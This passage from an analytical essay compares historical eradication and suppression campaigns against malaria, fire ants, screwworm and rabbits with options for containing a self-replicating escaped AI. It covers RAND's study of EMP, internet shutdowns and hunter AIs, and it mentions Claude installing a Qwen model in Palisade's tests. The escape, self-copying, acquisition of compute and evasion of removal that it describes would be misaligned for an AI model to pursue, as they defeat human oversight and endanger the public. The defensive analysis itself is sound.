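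Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, seemed to be one of the successes. Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth (2014), in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, report that the country had 17 cases in 1963, only six of them caught there. That April, officials stopped spraying everywhere except around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months and kept rising even after crews went back to the affected areas. By 1969 the country had recorded more than half a million.

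Seventeen cases in a country of about 10 million people was far below the level at which WHO's experts thought general spraying could end. But the reproduction number can be high even when there are few cases. The mosquitoes were still there, and without DDT each case could again lead to several more.

*Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* blames the resurgence on complacency, because the authorities disbanded many spraying teams. Nájera and colleagues add that the surveillance system did not react to four years of clear deterioration. Karunaweera and colleagues think the exact cause is unclear and also list migration, infected people without symptoms and insecticide resistance as possible causes. Researchers first found DDT resistance in Sri Lanka in 1969, after the epidemic, so resistance probably explains the slow recovery better than the resurgence.

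The worldwide campaign was also short of money after 1963, when it lost the American contributions that had made up more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria account. *The Global Health System* lists donor fatigue among the reasons for giving up, along with insecticide resistance and local opposition to the control measures. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted control as a valid step in countries where eradication was not yet feasible, but kept eradication as the ultimate goal.

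By then, the malaria campaign had achieved considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and relatively rich countries, according to *The Global Health System*. *A sticky situation* describes malaria elimination as unexpectedly stable, so Sri Lanka's relapse was not typical.

Malaria control was often poor after 1969, because many donors left when the goal changed from eradication to control. Severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in the mid-1970s. *The Global Health System* estimates that countries with malaria received $364 million in aid for control between 1975 and 1994, or about $18 million a year. The eradication campaign had spent more than $130 million a year, although that figure may include governments' own spending. Underfunded suppression looks cheap only if the growing damage from the disease is left out.

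Countries that gave up on eradicating malaria could still try again. Sri Lanka had no locally acquired cases in 2013, and WHO certified it malaria-free in 2016.

### Fire ants

The red imported fire ant, a stinging insect from South America, reached Mobile, Alabama, by ship in the 1930s. In 1957 Congress funded a joint federal and state programme to eradicate it. According to Nautilus' *Ants Go Marching* (2013), the first insecticide, heptachlor, also killed birds, dogs, cats and millions of fish. From 1962, crews used mirex mixed with soybean oil and spread on corn grits.

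A good ant bait has to kill slowly, so that workers can share it with the queen before they die. Such poisons are rare. Williams, in *The Development of Toxic Baits*, reports that US Department of Agriculture scientists had tested 7,110 chemicals and preparations as fire ant baits by the end of 1981, and only two had reached the market.

The ants spread anyway. In June 1975, officials from USDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) testified before Congress about what had gone wrong. The hearing record, *Fire Ant Eradication Program* (House Committee on Agriculture, 1975), shows that the infested area had grown from 26 million acres in 1959 to more than 126 million. USDA's figures for federal and state spending since 1958 add up to about $131 million, but Nautilus puts the cost of the mirex campaign alone at close to $200 million.

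USDA insisted that it could eradicate the ants. It had cleared 2 million acres in Georgia by 1969, using three treatments within 10 to 15 months. One treatment missed too many new colonies, because a new colony's workers don't start collecting food for more than two weeks, and the bait lasts only two or three days. USDA blamed EPA for limiting it to one treatment a year. It announced that it would end the programme that month, because continuing would mean "putting a pesticide into the environment forever" without getting rid of the ants.

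EPA replied that the limit had come from USDA, which had dropped eradication as a goal by 1972. EPA also had good reasons for caution, because Mirex hardly breaks down, had caused cancer in mice and rats, and killed crabs at very low doses. USDA had found it in 87 percent of its beef fat samples. In 1967 the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that eradication was not feasible, and would be inadvisable even if it were, because it could damage the environment.

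In the Georgia trial, crews cleared a large area but did not keep it clear. USDA had pushed the ants back to the state's southwestern corner by 1971, but by 1975 they covered more of Georgia than before. Texas A&M (2015) uses the example of 25 square miles with 640,000 nests. If each treatment destroyed 90 percent of the nests and none grew back, six treatments would leave less than one nest on average. At the same density, ten treatments would be enough for the whole area infested in 1975. Regrowth between treatments and queens flying in from untreated land were therefore bigger problems than the number of treatments needed.

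*Control of a Mobile Pest* (Carlson, 1975) compared treatment with the spread of the ants in nine states from 1959 to 1973. Treatment appeared to slow the spread only in North Carolina, Arkansas and Mississippi, near the northern edge of the ants' range. Carlson found little evidence that the ants would have occupied more land without the programme. In 1972, 29 percent of the treated land had no nests, so crews wasted the bait they spread there.

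EPA had cancelled the registration of the fire ant insecticide mirex by 1978. In *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant*, Drees and Gold (2003) write that the idea of eradicating fire ants from the Southeast was abandoned in the mid-1980s. The new aim was to prevent the problems the ants cause. On a golf course, for example, managers might kill nearly every ant on the greens but only keep numbers down on the fairways. Where there are few fire ant nests, Drees and Gold advise against spreading bait over the whole area, because it also kills native ants that compete with fire ants.

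Eradication looked more attractive in California, where officials found a fire ant infestation in 1998. Jetter, Hamilton and Klotz, in *Red imported fire ants threaten agriculture, wildlife and homes*, estimated that established fire ants would cost the state between $387 million and $989 million a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, permanently avoiding even the lower figure is worth about $9.7 billion, so a $90 million campaign would be worth trying with a 1 percent chance of success. The ants are still in southern California. This failure does not make the attempt a mistake, but it shows a weakness in the formula. When the damage is very large, the decision depends on whether the chance of success is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

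### Screwworm and the barrier in Panama

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, wild animals, pets and sometimes people. To fight it, factories breed huge numbers of the flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them, usually from aircraft. A wild female normally mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she leaves no offspring.

Suppose a wild population has a million males and a million females and would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. Each generation, aircraft release 9 million sterile males, which compete equally with the wild males for mates.

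| Generation | Wild males | Wild females that mate with a fertile male |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 9,500 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50 | less than 0.001% |
| 5 | 0 | |

Hunting goats gets harder as they become scarce, but releasing sterile males gets more effective as the wild population shrinks, because each release of the same size produces a higher ratio of sterile to wild males. The sterile males also search for the remaining females themselves, so people don't have to find them.

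The method fails if the wild population is too large. In this example, 9 million sterile males can shrink any population of fewer than 2.25 million wild males. Above that, too many females find fertile mates, and the population grows despite the releases. A factory that can easily supply enough sterile males to maintain a barrier may therefore be too small to stop an outbreak beyond the barrier.

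US officials considered the screwworm fly eradicated from the country in 1966, but it kept coming back from Mexico. The United States and its partners then pushed it south through Mexico and Central America to eastern Panama, where the land is narrow enough to make a barrier affordable. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) describes planes dropping billions of sterile flies over the decades to keep it out. By the definitions used here, this was an elimination, because the fly survived in South America and the releases had to continue indefinitely.

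The barrier failed in 2023, when Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* that the fly then spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico. By October 2026 those countries had recorded more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. The United States confirmed its first animal case of the outbreak on June 3, 2026, and had 116 by November 6, up from about 75 a week earlier.

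Scientists in the United States, Mexico and Panama are breeding sterile flies to fight the screwworm, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, but there are still too few. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported on November 29 that the shortage was hampering efforts to stop the screwworm, which was still spreading. More sterile flies alone may not be enough, because trucks can carry infested animals much farther than screwworms fly. USDA's plan therefore also restricts animal movement.

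The barrier spared ranchers in the United States and much of Central America decades of losses, so its failure does not make it a bad investment. But when a barrier works for a long time, people can easily forget why they are paying for it, and extra factories look wasteful until an outbreak makes them necessary.

### Measuring success without reaching zero

The spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth, is an example of good suppression. Its caterpillars strip the leaves from oaks and other trees. An amateur entomologist brought the moth from Europe to Massachusetts in the late 1860s, and some escaped. The state spent ten years trying to eradicate it before giving up in 1900.

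Since the 1990s, the US Forest Service and the states have run a programme called Slow the Spread along the edge of the infested area, from the upper Midwest to North Carolina. Females of this strain cannot fly, but people carry their eggs on vehicles, firewood and garden furniture. These eggs start small colonies ahead of the main population, and the colonies grow and merge with it.

Each year, workers set tens of thousands of traps baited with the female moth's scent. Where they find a new colony, they usually spread a synthetic version of the scent so that males cannot find females, or spray a bacterial insecticide that kills caterpillars. They leave most of the infested area alone. The moth used to advance about 21 kilometres a year, and the programme has cut that rate by more than half.

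Slowing the moth is valuable even if it eventually spreads everywhere. Suppose the moth is 420 kilometres from a forest and will do $10 million of damage there each year once it arrives. At 21 kilometres a year it arrives in 20 years, and at half that speed in 40. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the extra 20 years are worth about $62 million today.

Slow the Spread measures its results by how far the moth advances each year, which its managers can compare with the rate before the programme began. The fire ant programme reported acres treated, which measured only effort. According to the EPA, crews sprayed more land per year after the goal changed to control than they had while attempting eradication. Carlson found that treatment slowed the ants only near the northern edge, which suggests that crews should have concentrated there, as they do with the moth.

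Once people stop trying to eradicate a replicator, useful measures include the damage it does each year, how fast it spreads, and how much work it takes to keep both steady. If the damage stays level but the work doubles every few years, suppression is failing.

### Living with escaped AI

People already live with spam and botnets. Criminals send enormous amounts of spam, but filters stop most of it before anyone reads it. Police do not expect to remove every infected machine. A self-copying AI population could become a similar nuisance if its copies stayed weak, held only a small share of the world's computing power, and did not improve faster than the defences against them.

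The case for tolerating an escaped AI is strongest when it is a small open-weight model. The chance of eradication, p in the formula, is close to zero because lawful copies are on so many disks. The extra damage, d, may also be modest, since criminals can already download the same model. The saving in suppression costs, s, would be small too, because companies would still have to patch their machines and watch for intruders after one model was eradicated.

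The defenders may also gain an advantage over time. If the copies keep the same weights, they will fall further behind the models that protect networks. If damage and suppression costs fell by 10 percent a year, as in the table's last row, even an eradication attempt with a 50 percent chance of success would be worth less than a third of what it would be if those costs stayed constant.

The comparison with spam fails if the copies can improve. Without training a better model themselves, they could download a newer open-weight one and run it with their old harness and notes, much as Claude installed a Qwen model in Palisade's tests. The copies would then improve whenever open-weight models did. Defenders might keep a lead of some months, but it would not widen.

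A small share of computing power is reassuring only if it stays small. If a population of AI copies started with 0.01 percent of the world's computing power and doubled its share every year, it would have more than 10 percent after ten years. Copies could increase their share by earning money to buy more servers, or by moving onto cheaper hardware as small models improve. With spam, only the people who send it can reinvest the profits.

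Defences with a fixed capacity have a tipping point, as releases of sterile flies do. Suppose response teams can clean 1,000 machines a day and the population doubles every three days, as in the earlier examples. The teams can shrink a population of up to about 4,850 copies, but a larger one would keep growing despite their work. If they lost track of 1,000 copies for nine days, there would be 8,000, too many for the same teams to bring down. They could recover by adding staff or automated tools, if they did so quickly enough.

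Sri Lanka took more than 40 years to recover from its lapse. Supporters of eradication worry that during a lapse the copies could gain so much money, hardware or political protection that nobody could ever push them back. Even a 1 percent chance of this each year would add up to about 40 percent over 50 years. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 trillion would add $1 billion a year to the expected damage. In the original example, this would raise the value of an attempt from $625 million to about $13 billion.

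That argument has limits too, because nobody knows the yearly chance of such a lapse, and a large enough possible loss can make almost any campaign look worthwhile, as in California. Spending more does not help if no available method works. A campaign could also cause damage itself, as heptachlor did, or take people away from the defences that were keeping the population small.

The two views therefore suit different populations. A few thousand copies of an ageing small model that steal computing time might be tolerable. But copies of a frontier model that were earning money and adding hardware would not be, even if they had done little harm so far, because the harm from waiting would keep growing.

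A government that chose to tolerate an escaped AI would need to keep checking that the conditions for doing so still held. It could test captured copies each year to see whether they had improved, estimate how much hardware they were using, and record how long defenders took to counter each new attack method. It could also decide in advance which results would make it attempt eradication again. In Sri Lanka, surveillance recorded four years of rising malaria, but the authorities did not act in time.

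## Measures meant to reach every copy at once

A government that had tolerated an escaped AI might later decide that every copy had to stop immediately. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways the United States might attempt this without waiting for other countries: a nuclear pulse that damages electronics, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that attack the escaped AI. The paper assumes that the AI is spreading around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. The first two measures would be hard to justify in a lesser emergency.

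### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The pulse's electric field can reach 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across a centimetre of wire, which can destroy a small component connected to it.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, so the same centimetre of wire would pick up 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Without setting off a real pulse, nobody can know how many computers would survive, but Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities would be relatively well shielded.

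The pulse from one explosion would affect more than a million square kilometres, but it would be close to its maximum strength in only about 100,000 of them. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The United States would also have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

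Long cables pick up the most energy from the pulse, so the power grid is especially vulnerable. Many stored copies would probably survive, because a disk in a drawer has no cables attached. People would meanwhile lose the electricity and communications they needed to look for those copies. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the pulse is viable, and points out that if defenders know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power there instead.

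### An internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would not destroy any copies, but it could stop them from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three methods.

The first measure uses the messages that the internet's roughly 200,000 separately run networks exchange to show which addresses each can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their messages at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automated monitoring might reverse the withdrawals.

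The second measure targets the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is probably the easiest shutdown to order. About a day after the shutdown, most lookups would fail. However, a program can connect without a lookup if it has stored the numerical address, so the measure might hurt people more than the AI.

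The third is to physically disconnect equipment. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and many connections within countries would still work.

This partial shutdown would slow the spread of a frontier model much more than that of a small one. If a copy could send only one megabit a second, a 13-gigabyte model would take 29 hours to transfer, a 372-gigabyte model 34 days, and a 2.5-terabyte model more than seven months. Existing copies could still coordinate, because a few kilobytes of notes would arrive in under a second. Copies could also keep spreading between machines in the same building.

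Financial systems, emergency services, traffic control and many industrial plants depend on the internet. Defenders also depend on it to distribute patches, run sinkholes and clean machines remotely. Vermeer notes that people would have to organise the removal of the AI without the internet.

### Holdouts and reconnection

*Environments for killing AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong about computing as of 2013, imagines governments trying to switch off every computer in the world. They announce the hour on television, send leaflets to every home, and enforce the order with police and a power blackout. Restarting every machine from a clean disc before reconnecting the internet would still take days. The blackout might miss hospitals, which have their own power sources. Some gamers would reload saved games from infected memory sticks, and some people would refuse to take part, thinking it was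 a conspiracy. The AI might also have paid somebody to keep a few discs and run them later. Announcing the shutdown publicly would also give the AI time to prepare.

Reinstalling software from a clean disc can restore old security flaws. According to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, Microsoft was still removing the 2003 worm Blaster from hundreds of computers a day. Jason Garms, a manager on its anti-malware team, thought these were reinfections. Some owners had reinstalled Windows from the original disc, which did not include the patch. A worldwide reinstallation from old discs could leave millions of machines with the same problem just before they reconnected.

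A shutdown therefore has to be nearly complete to do more than delay the AI. If 1,000 of a million copies survived and doubled every three days after reconnection, there would be a million again in 30 days.

### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the escaped AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would break into infected machines and delete the escaped AI.

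Digital vermin would have to modify themselves to get into new kinds of machines and survive the escaped AI's attempts to remove them. A built-in kill switch would let people stop the vermin afterwards, but the escaped AI might find the switch and use it first.

A hunter would have to beat the escaped AI while staying under human control. Vermeer warns that restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it less effective. But the hunter could use whole data centres openly, while the escaped AI would have to steal or hide its computing power. Neither tool could reach a disconnected disk.

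People have already released replicators to fight other replicators, both on computers and in the wild.

#### Welchia and Hajime

Blaster began infecting Windows computers on August 11, 2003, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. A week later somebody released another worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, then tried to remove Blaster and install the patch.

Welchia sent so many messages searching for other machines that it clogged networks. *Urgent* (Pearson, 2003), an alert to university security staff, described serious slowdowns at several universities. Theresa Rowe, who ran technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, replied that the worm had effectively stopped all traffic there, although a power outage had made things worse. *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reported that Welchia also made Windows 2000 machines unstable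 and installed a file-transfer server that left infected machines less secure.

Welchia seems to have had little success against Blaster. Blaster's activity had already fallen sharply before Welchia appeared, and it was still spreading a year later. Welchia's most useful feature was its expiry date. Its author had programmed it to remove itself from the start of 2004. *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (Van Dussen, 2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 percent of infected machines by then, and that the worm removed itself from the rest when they restarted. This is one network operator's estimate, but it suggests that the expiry date removed more copies than people did. A hunter that could rewrite its own code might lose such a limit.

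The Hajime worm, which researchers discovered in October 2016, competes with the Mirai botnet for cameras, routers and other household devices. It logs in with the same default passwords as Mirai, then blocks four network ports that such malware commonly uses. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) quotes a message that Hajime's author displayed on infected devices: "Just a white hat, securing some systems."

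Hajime's protection against Mirai exists only in the device's memory, so restarting the device erases it. Mirai, Hajime or another worm may then take over, depending on which finds the device first. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* reports up to about 95,000 active devices, but a typical infection lasted only about five hours. Hajime therefore has to keep reinfecting devices to keep Mirai out, so it suppresses Mirai without eradicating it.

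Herwig and colleagues found no attacks by the Hajime botnet, but its creator kept a way to install new software on every infected device, so the devices' owners had to trust a stranger not to use the network for attacks. A government that released a hunter AI would be asking other governments for similar trust.

#### Rabbits and toads in Australia

In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its European rabbits. Mosquitoes spread it across the country, and rabbit numbers fell by more than 90 percent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

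The original strain of myxoma virus killed 99.8 percent of infected rabbits. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* describes how strains that killed 90 to 99 percent became dominant within two years, even though people kept releasing the original. A strain that kills 90 percent leaves 50 times as many survivors as the original. Rabbits with a weaker strain lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and pass it on.

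The rabbits also evolved resistance, and their numbers gradually recovered. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that some strains of the virus collected in the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had, probably because the virus had adapted to resistant wild rabbits.

Australia imported a second rabbit virus in the 1990s. *Optimising the Delivery of RHDV to Rabbits for Biocontrol* says that land managers still need other methods because the two viruses do not fully control rabbits. Even so, *First Detection of Benign Rabbit Caliciviruses in Chile* cites an estimate that biological control of Australia's rabbits brought benefits of more than AU$70 billion between 1950 and 2011.

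The virus did more harm in Europe, where rabbits are native. Two years after the Australian release, a private individual released it in France, and it spread to England. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* reports that rabbit numbers there fell by more than 90 percent. In Spain, this virus and a later one killed so many rabbits that the Iberian lynx had less food.

In 1935, scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released about 2,400 of their young to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles but spread across northern Australia, eating many other animals and poisoning native predators that tried to eat them.

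Digital vermin that modified themselves could evolve as the myxoma virus did. The versions that copied themselves best would become the most common, whether or not they did much to stop the escaped AI. A hunter with fixed weights would be less likely to change in this way. Unlike the virus, which cannot survive without rabbits, it could also survive without its target, so it could in principle delete the last copy of the AI.

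Like the toad, a hunter could do harm beyond its target. In the earlier example of an open-weight model, even a good test flagged about 100 lawful copies for every unauthorised one. A hunter that deleted every copy it flagged would do far more damage to lawful users than to the escaped AI.

### A simulated crisis meeting

A government has to recognise that it is dealing with an escaped AI before it chooses any of these measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND asked 50 people to play senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

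The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They also heard reports of similar attacks in other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

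The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an escaped AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. In that case, mobilising against China in the first week could ruin the cooperation they would need in the second. If the copies doubled every three days, there would be five times as many a week later.

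Many players thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about removal, because they knew from the scenario that the AI had already spread worldwide. Their requests are more informative. They wanted to shut down specific dangerous systems, but did not know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. Some suggested building physical switches into such systems. Players also identified steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

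### What partial measures could buy

Suppose a shutdown and clean-up remove some of a million copies, and the rest double in number every three days after reconnection. The last column assumes that response teams can find every remaining copy and clean 1,000 machines a day, as in the earlier example.

| Copies removed | Copies left | Time to return to a million if nobody intervenes | Could the teams finish? |
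|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 10 days | No |
| 99% | 10,000 | 20 days | No |
| 99.6% | 4,000 | 24 days | Yes, in about 8 days |
| 99.99% | 100 | 40 days | Yes, on the first day |

Each tenfold reduction gains only about ten more days, which is little benefit from a worldwide shutdown. But a reduction that brings the population within the teams' capacity could be much more useful. Here, the small difference between removing 99 and 99.6 percent determines whether the teams can clear the rest. They would still miss stored copies and any running ones they could not find.

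Time offline also helps if defenders use it to slow the AI's spread after reconnection. They could patch the flaws it was using, change stolen passwords, or install a detector on every network before letting it reconnect. A country could do this on its own by cutting its international connections and reopening its networks one at a time, much as the team on South Georgia cleared the island in blocks. This approach would avoid some of the damage of a complete shutdown, but a satellite link or an infected laptop could bring the AI back.

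The LessWrong post also suggests that defenders could stop short of eradication by concentrating on about a million well-equipped networks, such as those of offices and universities, and accepting that a few copies would survive elsewhere. Those copies might be tolerable if they could not get enough computing power to keep up with the defenders' own AI. One commenter objected that a surviving AI would probably return, which is a reasonable worry if the defenders ever stop watching.

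Vermeer leaves local measures out of the comparison, but concludes that a single global measure is unlikely to work, so governments would probably have to rely on fast, coordinated local and national action. That requires planning before a crisis. Data centre operators, for example, would need to know who can order them to disconnect, how to confirm an order is genuine if the AI has compromised normal communications, and what checks they must pass before reconnecting.
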